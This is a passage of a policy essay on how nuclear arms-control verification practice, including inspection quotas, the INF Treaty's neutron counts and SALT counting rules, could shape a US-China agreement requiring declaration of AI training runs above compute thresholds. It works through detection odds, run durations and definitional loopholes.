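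Other projects already have participants from both fields. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, runs an initiative on AI in nuclear command. Its committee and working groups include the head of MIRI and a retired general who once commanded US nuclear forces, as well as Hersman and Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official. McKeon belongs to one of the working groups.

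The Institute for Security and Technology also runs the training programme that Murphy described, for mid-career national security professionals. Its *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* lists first participants who include people developing monitoring technology for future arms control agreements at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Others manage the State Department risk reduction centre's communication lines, which carried New START notifications. Such practitioners are missing from the literature, but they attend to learn about AI, and designing limits on it is not part of the programme.

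Uppsala's AI governance group links arms control and AI governance at a senior level. Hatz leads the group, and Allan Dafoe, who wrote about the Baruch Plan with Zaidi and now works at Google DeepMind, advises it.

The most direct attempt to use past agreements for AI verification is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by the Safe AI Forum. Its twelve authors include Jeffrey Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear safety technology, José Jaime Villalobos, who reviewed proposals for AI institutions with Maas, and the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. Shih and colleagues draw on earlier cooperation to ask how far the United States and China could check each other's commitments on AI safety. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governing AI at home is more urgent.

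## What negotiating and inspection practice would change in an AI agreement

Neglecting treaty practice does harm only if knowing it would change the terms of an agreement. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, who takes his history from scholars of arms control, imagines a US-Chinese deal that bans undeclared training runs above a computing threshold. That deal is specific enough to test whether knowing treaty practice would change its terms.

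Under this deal, either of the two governments could train as powerful a model as it liked, provided the other knew. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but thinks it could still reduce the harm from surprise. He also concedes that a deal between two countries would not be enough in practice, since others host relevant chips and cloud services.

### How long a forbidden run takes

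Daley names no threshold. A convenient one to try is 10^26 operations, which Anthropic called a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Suppose each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. Then

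days = operations / (chips × 5 × 10^14 × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

| Chips | Run of 10^26 operations | Run of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 25,000 | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 10,000 | 231 days | 23 days |
| 2,500 | 2.5 years | 93 days |

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month. If AI inspectors adopted the same goal, a violator with 100,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days, a week before the deadline. If inspectors visited every 30 days, a run that began on a random day would have a 77% chance of overlapping with a visit, but an owner who knew the schedule could start just after one. The same run on 25,000 chips would take about three months, so inspectors would visit three times during it.

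But cheating faster is easier to notice, because a larger cluster draws more power. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the larger cluster needs 140 megawatts and the smaller one 35.

Daley points out that a system detects a run too late to give warning if the developer has already trained and copied the model. He therefore wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and consequences that both sides have agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets. Existing challenge procedures may be too slow. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can keep challenge inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. That delay is tolerable for a run of 23 days, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10^25 operations in half of those 108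 hours.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Under a treaty with a 10^26 threshold, an equally efficient Chinese developer could have trained most of them without telling Washington. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made a similar point about domestic rules in remarks reported by IT之家, and said the company had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 since June.

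On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on compute verification. Another commenter inferred that covert projects are easier than the *Plan A* scenario assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest ones could have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of the strongest, might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and that later efficiency gains might have cut the requirement for matching it to 10^26. If these guesses are right, a threshold of 10^26 would only just cover a model of that strength, and would soon miss it as efficiency improved further.

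### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 talks on a complete test ban stalled partly because Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Private conversations with American officials had led Khrushchev to believe that Washington would settle for about three. Mayhew and colleagues, who include former negotiators, warn of such misunderstandings, saying that counterparts "might not have said exactly what you believe they meant".

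No calculation could have settled the choice between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose seismographs left 50 tremors a year unexplained, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three inspections would find the test 6% of the time, and seven would find it 14% of the time. Intelligence reports would have improved the odds, but seismology could not establish what chance of detection was adequate. A government also had to judge whether even a small chance of exposure would deter cheating.

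Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, on which Daley relies here, shows how governments and their critics fought over this choice. Technical evidence about detection limits, the cost of evasion and false alarm rates narrows the options, but the choice among those that remain is political. Opponents of a test ban, for example, cited "cavity decoupling", in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and whether the explosion could be detected in other ways. Opponents chose assumptions that made cheating look easier, while supporters stressed how hard it would be.

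Opponents of an AI agreement could argue that it can't be verified because developers could spread a training run over many small sites. Daley expects them to treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable, and calls some of their demands "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

Papers on compute contain part of this lesson. Somebody has to choose the probability of detection in Shavit's formula, and Shavit uses 90% for illustration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024), defines verification mechanisms as giving one party "greater confidence" in the other, which also leaves open how much confidence is enough.

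Shavit's formula, applied to Daley's case, shows that inspectors can gain greater confidence with few extra checks. Suppose a country has 5 million listed chips, 100,000 of them spend 23 days on a forbidden run, and each chip saves a fingerprint of its work every ten days on average. Inspectors would need to check about 165 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching the run, and about 330 for a 99% chance. Checking another 165 chips is a small request compared with the four extra visits disputed in 1963. But the formula covers only listed chips. If a critic believes that the other side has hidden a warehouse of chips, raising the chance from 90% to 99% would not reassure them, and neither government could settle the dispute by checking more listed chips.

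The right level of accuracy also depends on what the parties have promised. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work so auditors can check what share goes into making models more capable. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They argue that with strong auditing the error could stay near 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

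An error of 6% hardly matters when the aim is to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but it would be far too large for Daley's deal. In a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 39 days. The IAEA avoids this problem by comparing missing plutonium with a fixed quantity, whatever the size of the plant.

Before choosing instruments, a drafter who took the 1963 dispute seriously would therefore settle the smallest undeclared run that the system must detect, the probability of detecting it, and the time allowed. Mayhew and colleagues observe that each state develops its own idea of a "significant" violation and an "acceptable" chance of detecting it, and that these ideas converge only in negotiation. To limit later arguments, Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides test possible evasions against scenarios agreed in advance, with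 disclosed funding and independent replication. The panel would publish its conclusions and their uncertainty but keep its methods secret to avoid helping cheats. He admits that it would achieve nothing if either government distrusted it.

### What a neutron count gave away

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states often fail to agree on limits that would save both sides money. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, without revealing so much that it endangers that state. They test this explanation on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. By their estimate, these contests account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

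In a simplified model, an agreement is possible only if the monitored state can safely allow enough openness to reassure the state monitoring it.

Better analysis lowers both *s* and *a*. Daley warns that a stronger monitor can make agreement harder. This is true when *s* falls faster than *a*, but he offers no evidence about which would fall faster for AI.

The gap between the two numbers varies by technology, for the reasons Hickey took from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception*. Daley borrows their contrast between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. He places computing clusters in between, because the building is easy to find but the same machines may serve customers, intelligence agencies and military programmes.

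The neutron readings under the INF Treaty are an example of narrow measurement. Fujimoto and Benz call the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 "externally identical", but the treaty's text is more exact. Article VI allowed a country to build a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one, provided that it built no other such stage. The SS-25 had three stages and the SS-20 had two, but each travelled in a closed canister, so inspectors could not tell them apart by looking. A neutron detector outside the canister could distinguish the SS-20's three warheads from the SS-25's one without revealing how the warheads worked.

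Article VI deserves more attention from AI writers than the detector does, because it limited how closely a permitted object could resemble a banned one. A treaty can make uses easier to tell apart, although Vaynman and Volpe treat that ease mainly as a property of the technology. An AI agreement could require that clusters reserved for serving customers lack the fast connections between chips that large training runs need. Inspectors could then check cables and switches without needing to see data. The rule would not cover everything, since developers also use customer-serving chips to generate training material, but it would reduce the number of buildings that need closer inspection.

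American monitors outside a Soviet missile factory limited their inspections in a similar way. *If you can't trust, then verify* notes that they X-rayed only containers big enough to hold a banned missile. Anything smaller left without inspection, which kept most of the factory's work secret.

Later projects tried to measure more sensitive objects and did less well. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which would have placed surplus weapons material under international checks. According to Mayhew and colleagues, its main contribution was a system that tested whether an object had certain attributes of weapons-grade material, with an "information barrier" between the raw measurements and the inspector. The barrier created a new problem, because a narrow range of accepted readings reveals a good deal about any object that passes,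 while a wide range lets a cheat fool the device with other radioactive material. The initiative ended after political interest faded, before the parties had settled how inspectors could trust the equipment.

Papers on compute, including Shavit's and Baker's, reflect the main lesson of this section better than they reflect the section's other lessons. Lawfare presents cryptographic techniques for protecting secrets as a great improvement on earlier methods that relied on people looking at sensitive things. They are an improvement, but neutron detectors and X-ray scanners had already replaced some human observation.

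The nuclear projects would add attention to the device itself. An inspected government will fear that a monitoring chip is a spying tool, and the inspecting government will fear that its rival has rigged it. Mayhew and colleagues describe a separate procedure for each fear. The host certifies the equipment before it enters the site, and the inspectors authenticate it before they trust its readings. An AI agreement would need both procedures, and each would take longer than a 23-day run allows, so the parties would have to finish them before the agreement took effect.

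Daley's own addition is that even a "yes" or "no" answer gives something away if the inspector asks often enough. If each of 50 data centres reported daily whether it was carrying out an undeclared run, they would send 18,250 reports a year. Any record of when the reports arrived, or of outages that delayed them, would help a rival work out how reliable the country's computing is. Monthly reports would cut the total to 600, but a fast run would be over before the next report.

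One solution would be a single daily answer for the whole country, with visits to individual sites only when the answer is "yes" or missing. On days when the answer is "no", the inspecting side would learn nothing about any particular building. Daley would also limit how long inspectors could keep data, because a rival could later analyse it with better software. He wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, which he calls "filterability". He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but admits nobody has shown that filterability would hold for a whole agreement against a determined state. Filterability also would not restrain either country's spies, who get their information elsewhere.

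### Testing before there is a treaty

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the precedent AI writers cite most readily. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions it in the second sentence. Panda and McKeon illustrate their essay with a photograph of the American and Soviet flags side by side on a tower at the Nevada test site.

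That August the two countries measured an explosion in Nevada together, and in September they measured another at the Soviet site in what is now Kazakhstan. This let them compare the distant seismographs the Soviets preferred with the Americans' preferred method, a cable buried near the explosive. They had already signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped tests at 150 kilotons, fourteen years earlier, and it took effect in 1990 after they had written new verification rules. The experiment is therefore a precedent for rivals that have already accepted a limit.

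The Group of Scientific Experts is a better precedent for technical work done before a treaty. It began in Geneva in 1976, twenty years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was ready for signature. Its members designed a worldwide exchange of seismic data and tested it in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The treaty's verification system incorporated concepts from this work. The resulting network functions, but the ban is not binding because the treaty has still not entered into force.

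Daley concludes that joint testing can come before political agreement, but the scientists had two decades and an established arms-control system, and neither is available for AI. He proposes short, revisable rounds of tests, which could start as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Companies, agencies, chip makers and independent scientists would measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

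Domestic politics may give governments another reason to test their inspection methods early. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. If that is right, a chance to negotiate may come with little notice, and governments that had not tested their methods would have to use untried checks or go without.

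In papers on compute governance, Shavit has already urged companies to practise inspections of their chips, and Sastry and colleagues have suggested pilot studies modelled on the 1988 experiment. Bucknall and colleagues go further and consider whether joint research would itself be dangerous, by advancing AI capabilities in general, helping a rival catch up, exposing secrets, or letting one side plant a hidden weakness in shared systems. Of the four areas of safety research they assess, they find verification mechanisms and shared protocols particularly suitable for rivals to work on together. They also note a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

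The 1988 experiment would give these pilot studies a clearer purpose, comparing two measurements of the same event. Each country could host one declared run of 10^24 operations, far below any threshold under discussion. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish it in 2.3 days, at a cost of about $1.7 million if a chip costs $3 an hour to rent. The host would calculate the run's size from its own records, and the visitors would estimate it from power use and network traffic. If the two estimates differed by a factor of three, negotiators would know before signing anything that a threshold of 10^26 operations in practice meant somewhere between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. Each side could bring its own instruments, which would avoid the shared systems that Bucknall and colleagues worry about.

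Countries without leading AI companies could also take part. Mayhew and colleagues describe how Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, worked together from 2007 to 2015 on ways to check the dismantling of warheads without exposing their design. A UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament expects to start work in 2027. An AI trial between two countries like Britain and Norway would be much easier to arrange than one between the United States and China, and could find many of the same faults in the equipment.

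### What counts as a run

In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop building new launchers for long-range land-based missiles, but they did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. Because the agreement counted launchers rather than warheads, both countries were able to expand their arsenals by fitting several warheads to their missiles, without adding land-based launchers.

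SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but never ratified, was meant to fix this. According to Mayhew and colleagues, it would have allowed each side 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with multiple warheads, within a ceiling of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, so the negotiators counted by type. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher of that type counted toward the 1,200, whatever it held. The rule overstated some forces but could work without inspectors.

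Daley's deal has the same weakness as SALT I unless its drafters define a training run with care. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, at least four readings of the rule would let a large project through:

- **Stages.** A developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stops, and later continues with 6 × 10^25 more. Neither stage crosses the threshold, but the finished model has used 1.2 × 10^26.
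- **Sites.** Four data centres in different provinces each do a quarter of the work. Each site performs 2.5 × 10^25 operations.
- **Precision.** Chips can do arithmetic with numbers of 8 or 16 bits. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at the 8-bit kind, compared with the usual factor of two on older chips. The same chips running for the same time could therefore report 10^26 operations or 4.4 × 10^26.
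- **Use after training.** Daley points out that a reasoning model can gain abilities by computing for longer when it answers, with no new training run.

The first three have answers in treaty practice. An AI agreement could apply New START's lifecycle principle to each model and count all the operations that went into it, wherever they took place, including those used for any earlier model it was developed from. It could also convert all arithmetic to a standard precision. Daley recognises the problem of distributed runs and calls it one of accounting and attribution, not detection. The distinction is useful because inspectors who had found all the chips would still not know which runs to add together.

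Computing done after training is harder for the agreement to cover, because Daley wants warning of large training runs and this computing doesn't involve one. He accepts this, and says the agreement would monitor a feasible warning sign, not capability itself. The parties would have to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

The SALT II type rule suggests a different approach to all four. The parties could classify a cluster by what it can do, regardless of what its owner says it is doing. For instance, the agreement could require monitoring of every cluster with 25,000 or more connected chips, since a cluster that size could finish a run of 10^26 operations within about three months. Inspectors can count the chips in a building much more easily than they can establish what those chips computed. The drawback is that owners who train medical or weather models on large clusters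 would have to accept checks meant for others.

Some writers on AI have reached similar conclusions without drawing on the treaty history. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition of the computing that makes AI more capable, so that companies could promise to limit it. They want one that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They would rather count some harmless work than miss some that matters, which is the logic of the SALT II rule. The simplest definition, they note, would count everything an AI company does, but they exclude some safety research and product work to give companies a reason to do more of that work.

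Their definition would govern companies, not rival governments. It requires judgements, such as whether a project counts as safety research, that a domestic auditor with access to a company's files could make. Two governments that distrust each other would struggle to make those judgements, so Daley's deal would need cruder categories.

Papers on compute governance take thresholds seriously, but they tend to pay less attention to the rules for counting a training run's compute than to the devices that measure it. Panda and McKeon title a section of their essay "Definitions and mechanics are really annoying (and critical)". Mayhew and colleagues illustrate the effort involved with START I, whose inspection protocol ran to 74 pages. By contrast, the 2002 US-Russian treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, let each decide its mix of weapons, and contained no explicit verification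 provisions.

Negotiators sometimes leave a term vague on purpose so that both governments can sign. Mayhew and colleagues say this can work when the unclear point is a side issue, but may cause trouble later. In a deal about declaring training runs, the meaning of "training run" is a central issue.

Even a careful definition will produce disputes. Mayhew and colleagues partly blame the end of the INF Treaty on the two governments' failure to make full use of its private commission, and they warn that once a government makes an accusation publicly, its position tends to become fixed. An AI agreement could require a government to raise a suspected run privately before accusing anyone publicly. The private discussion would have to be very short, because the run on 100,000 chips would finish in less than a month.

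### Whether AI moves too fast for these methods

Kissinger and Allison objected in 2023 that AI outpaces slow negotiations, and the evidence for this has since become stronger. Epoch AI finds in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup beginning in April 2024.

Kaplan's disclosure adds a more specific difficulty. If recent gains came largely from better algorithms, as McCandlish said, then counting training operations is an increasingly poor measure of progress. McCandlish also expects AI systems to do more of the algorithmic research, so capabilities could advance faster even if training runs stayed the same size.

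This is a serious objection to a fixed threshold and to a twenty-year programme of joint tests. It is much weaker against the lessons from 1963 and the INF Treaty, which would apply to any quantity the two governments chose to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but described drawbacks to using pretraining loss as a limit. The measure ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

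Measuring loss instead of operations would not remove the old problems. Inspectors would have to test the raw model, which is one of a company's most valuable secrets, so the test would need stronger protection than a count of chips. Someone would still have to decide which score triggers a declaration. And a company that reached the limit could put its effort into reinforcement learning instead, much as the superpowers put more warheads on a limited number of missiles.

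A better reply to the objection is to make the threshold easy to change, but changing a treaty can be slow even under a simplified procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows technical changes without ratification by every member. In October 2018, after the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, England, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding nerve agents of that family to the convention's lists. The change took effect 20 months later, in June 2020. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, roughly Nesov's guess for 2026, a threshold would have to drop by a factor of six in that time to keep up. Anthropic, which needed nobody else's consent, lowered the threshold it recommends by a factor of ten within about a year.

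The parties could instead agree in advance that the threshold halves every six months unless both vote to stop it. The limit would then keep falling during a deadlock, whereas under an ordinary treaty an outdated limit would stay in place. Starting from 10^26 operations, the threshold would reach about 6 × 10^24 after two years. However, smaller runs finish sooner. A cluster of 100,000 chips would complete a run of that size in about 35 hours, so only continuous monitoring could give the other government any warning.
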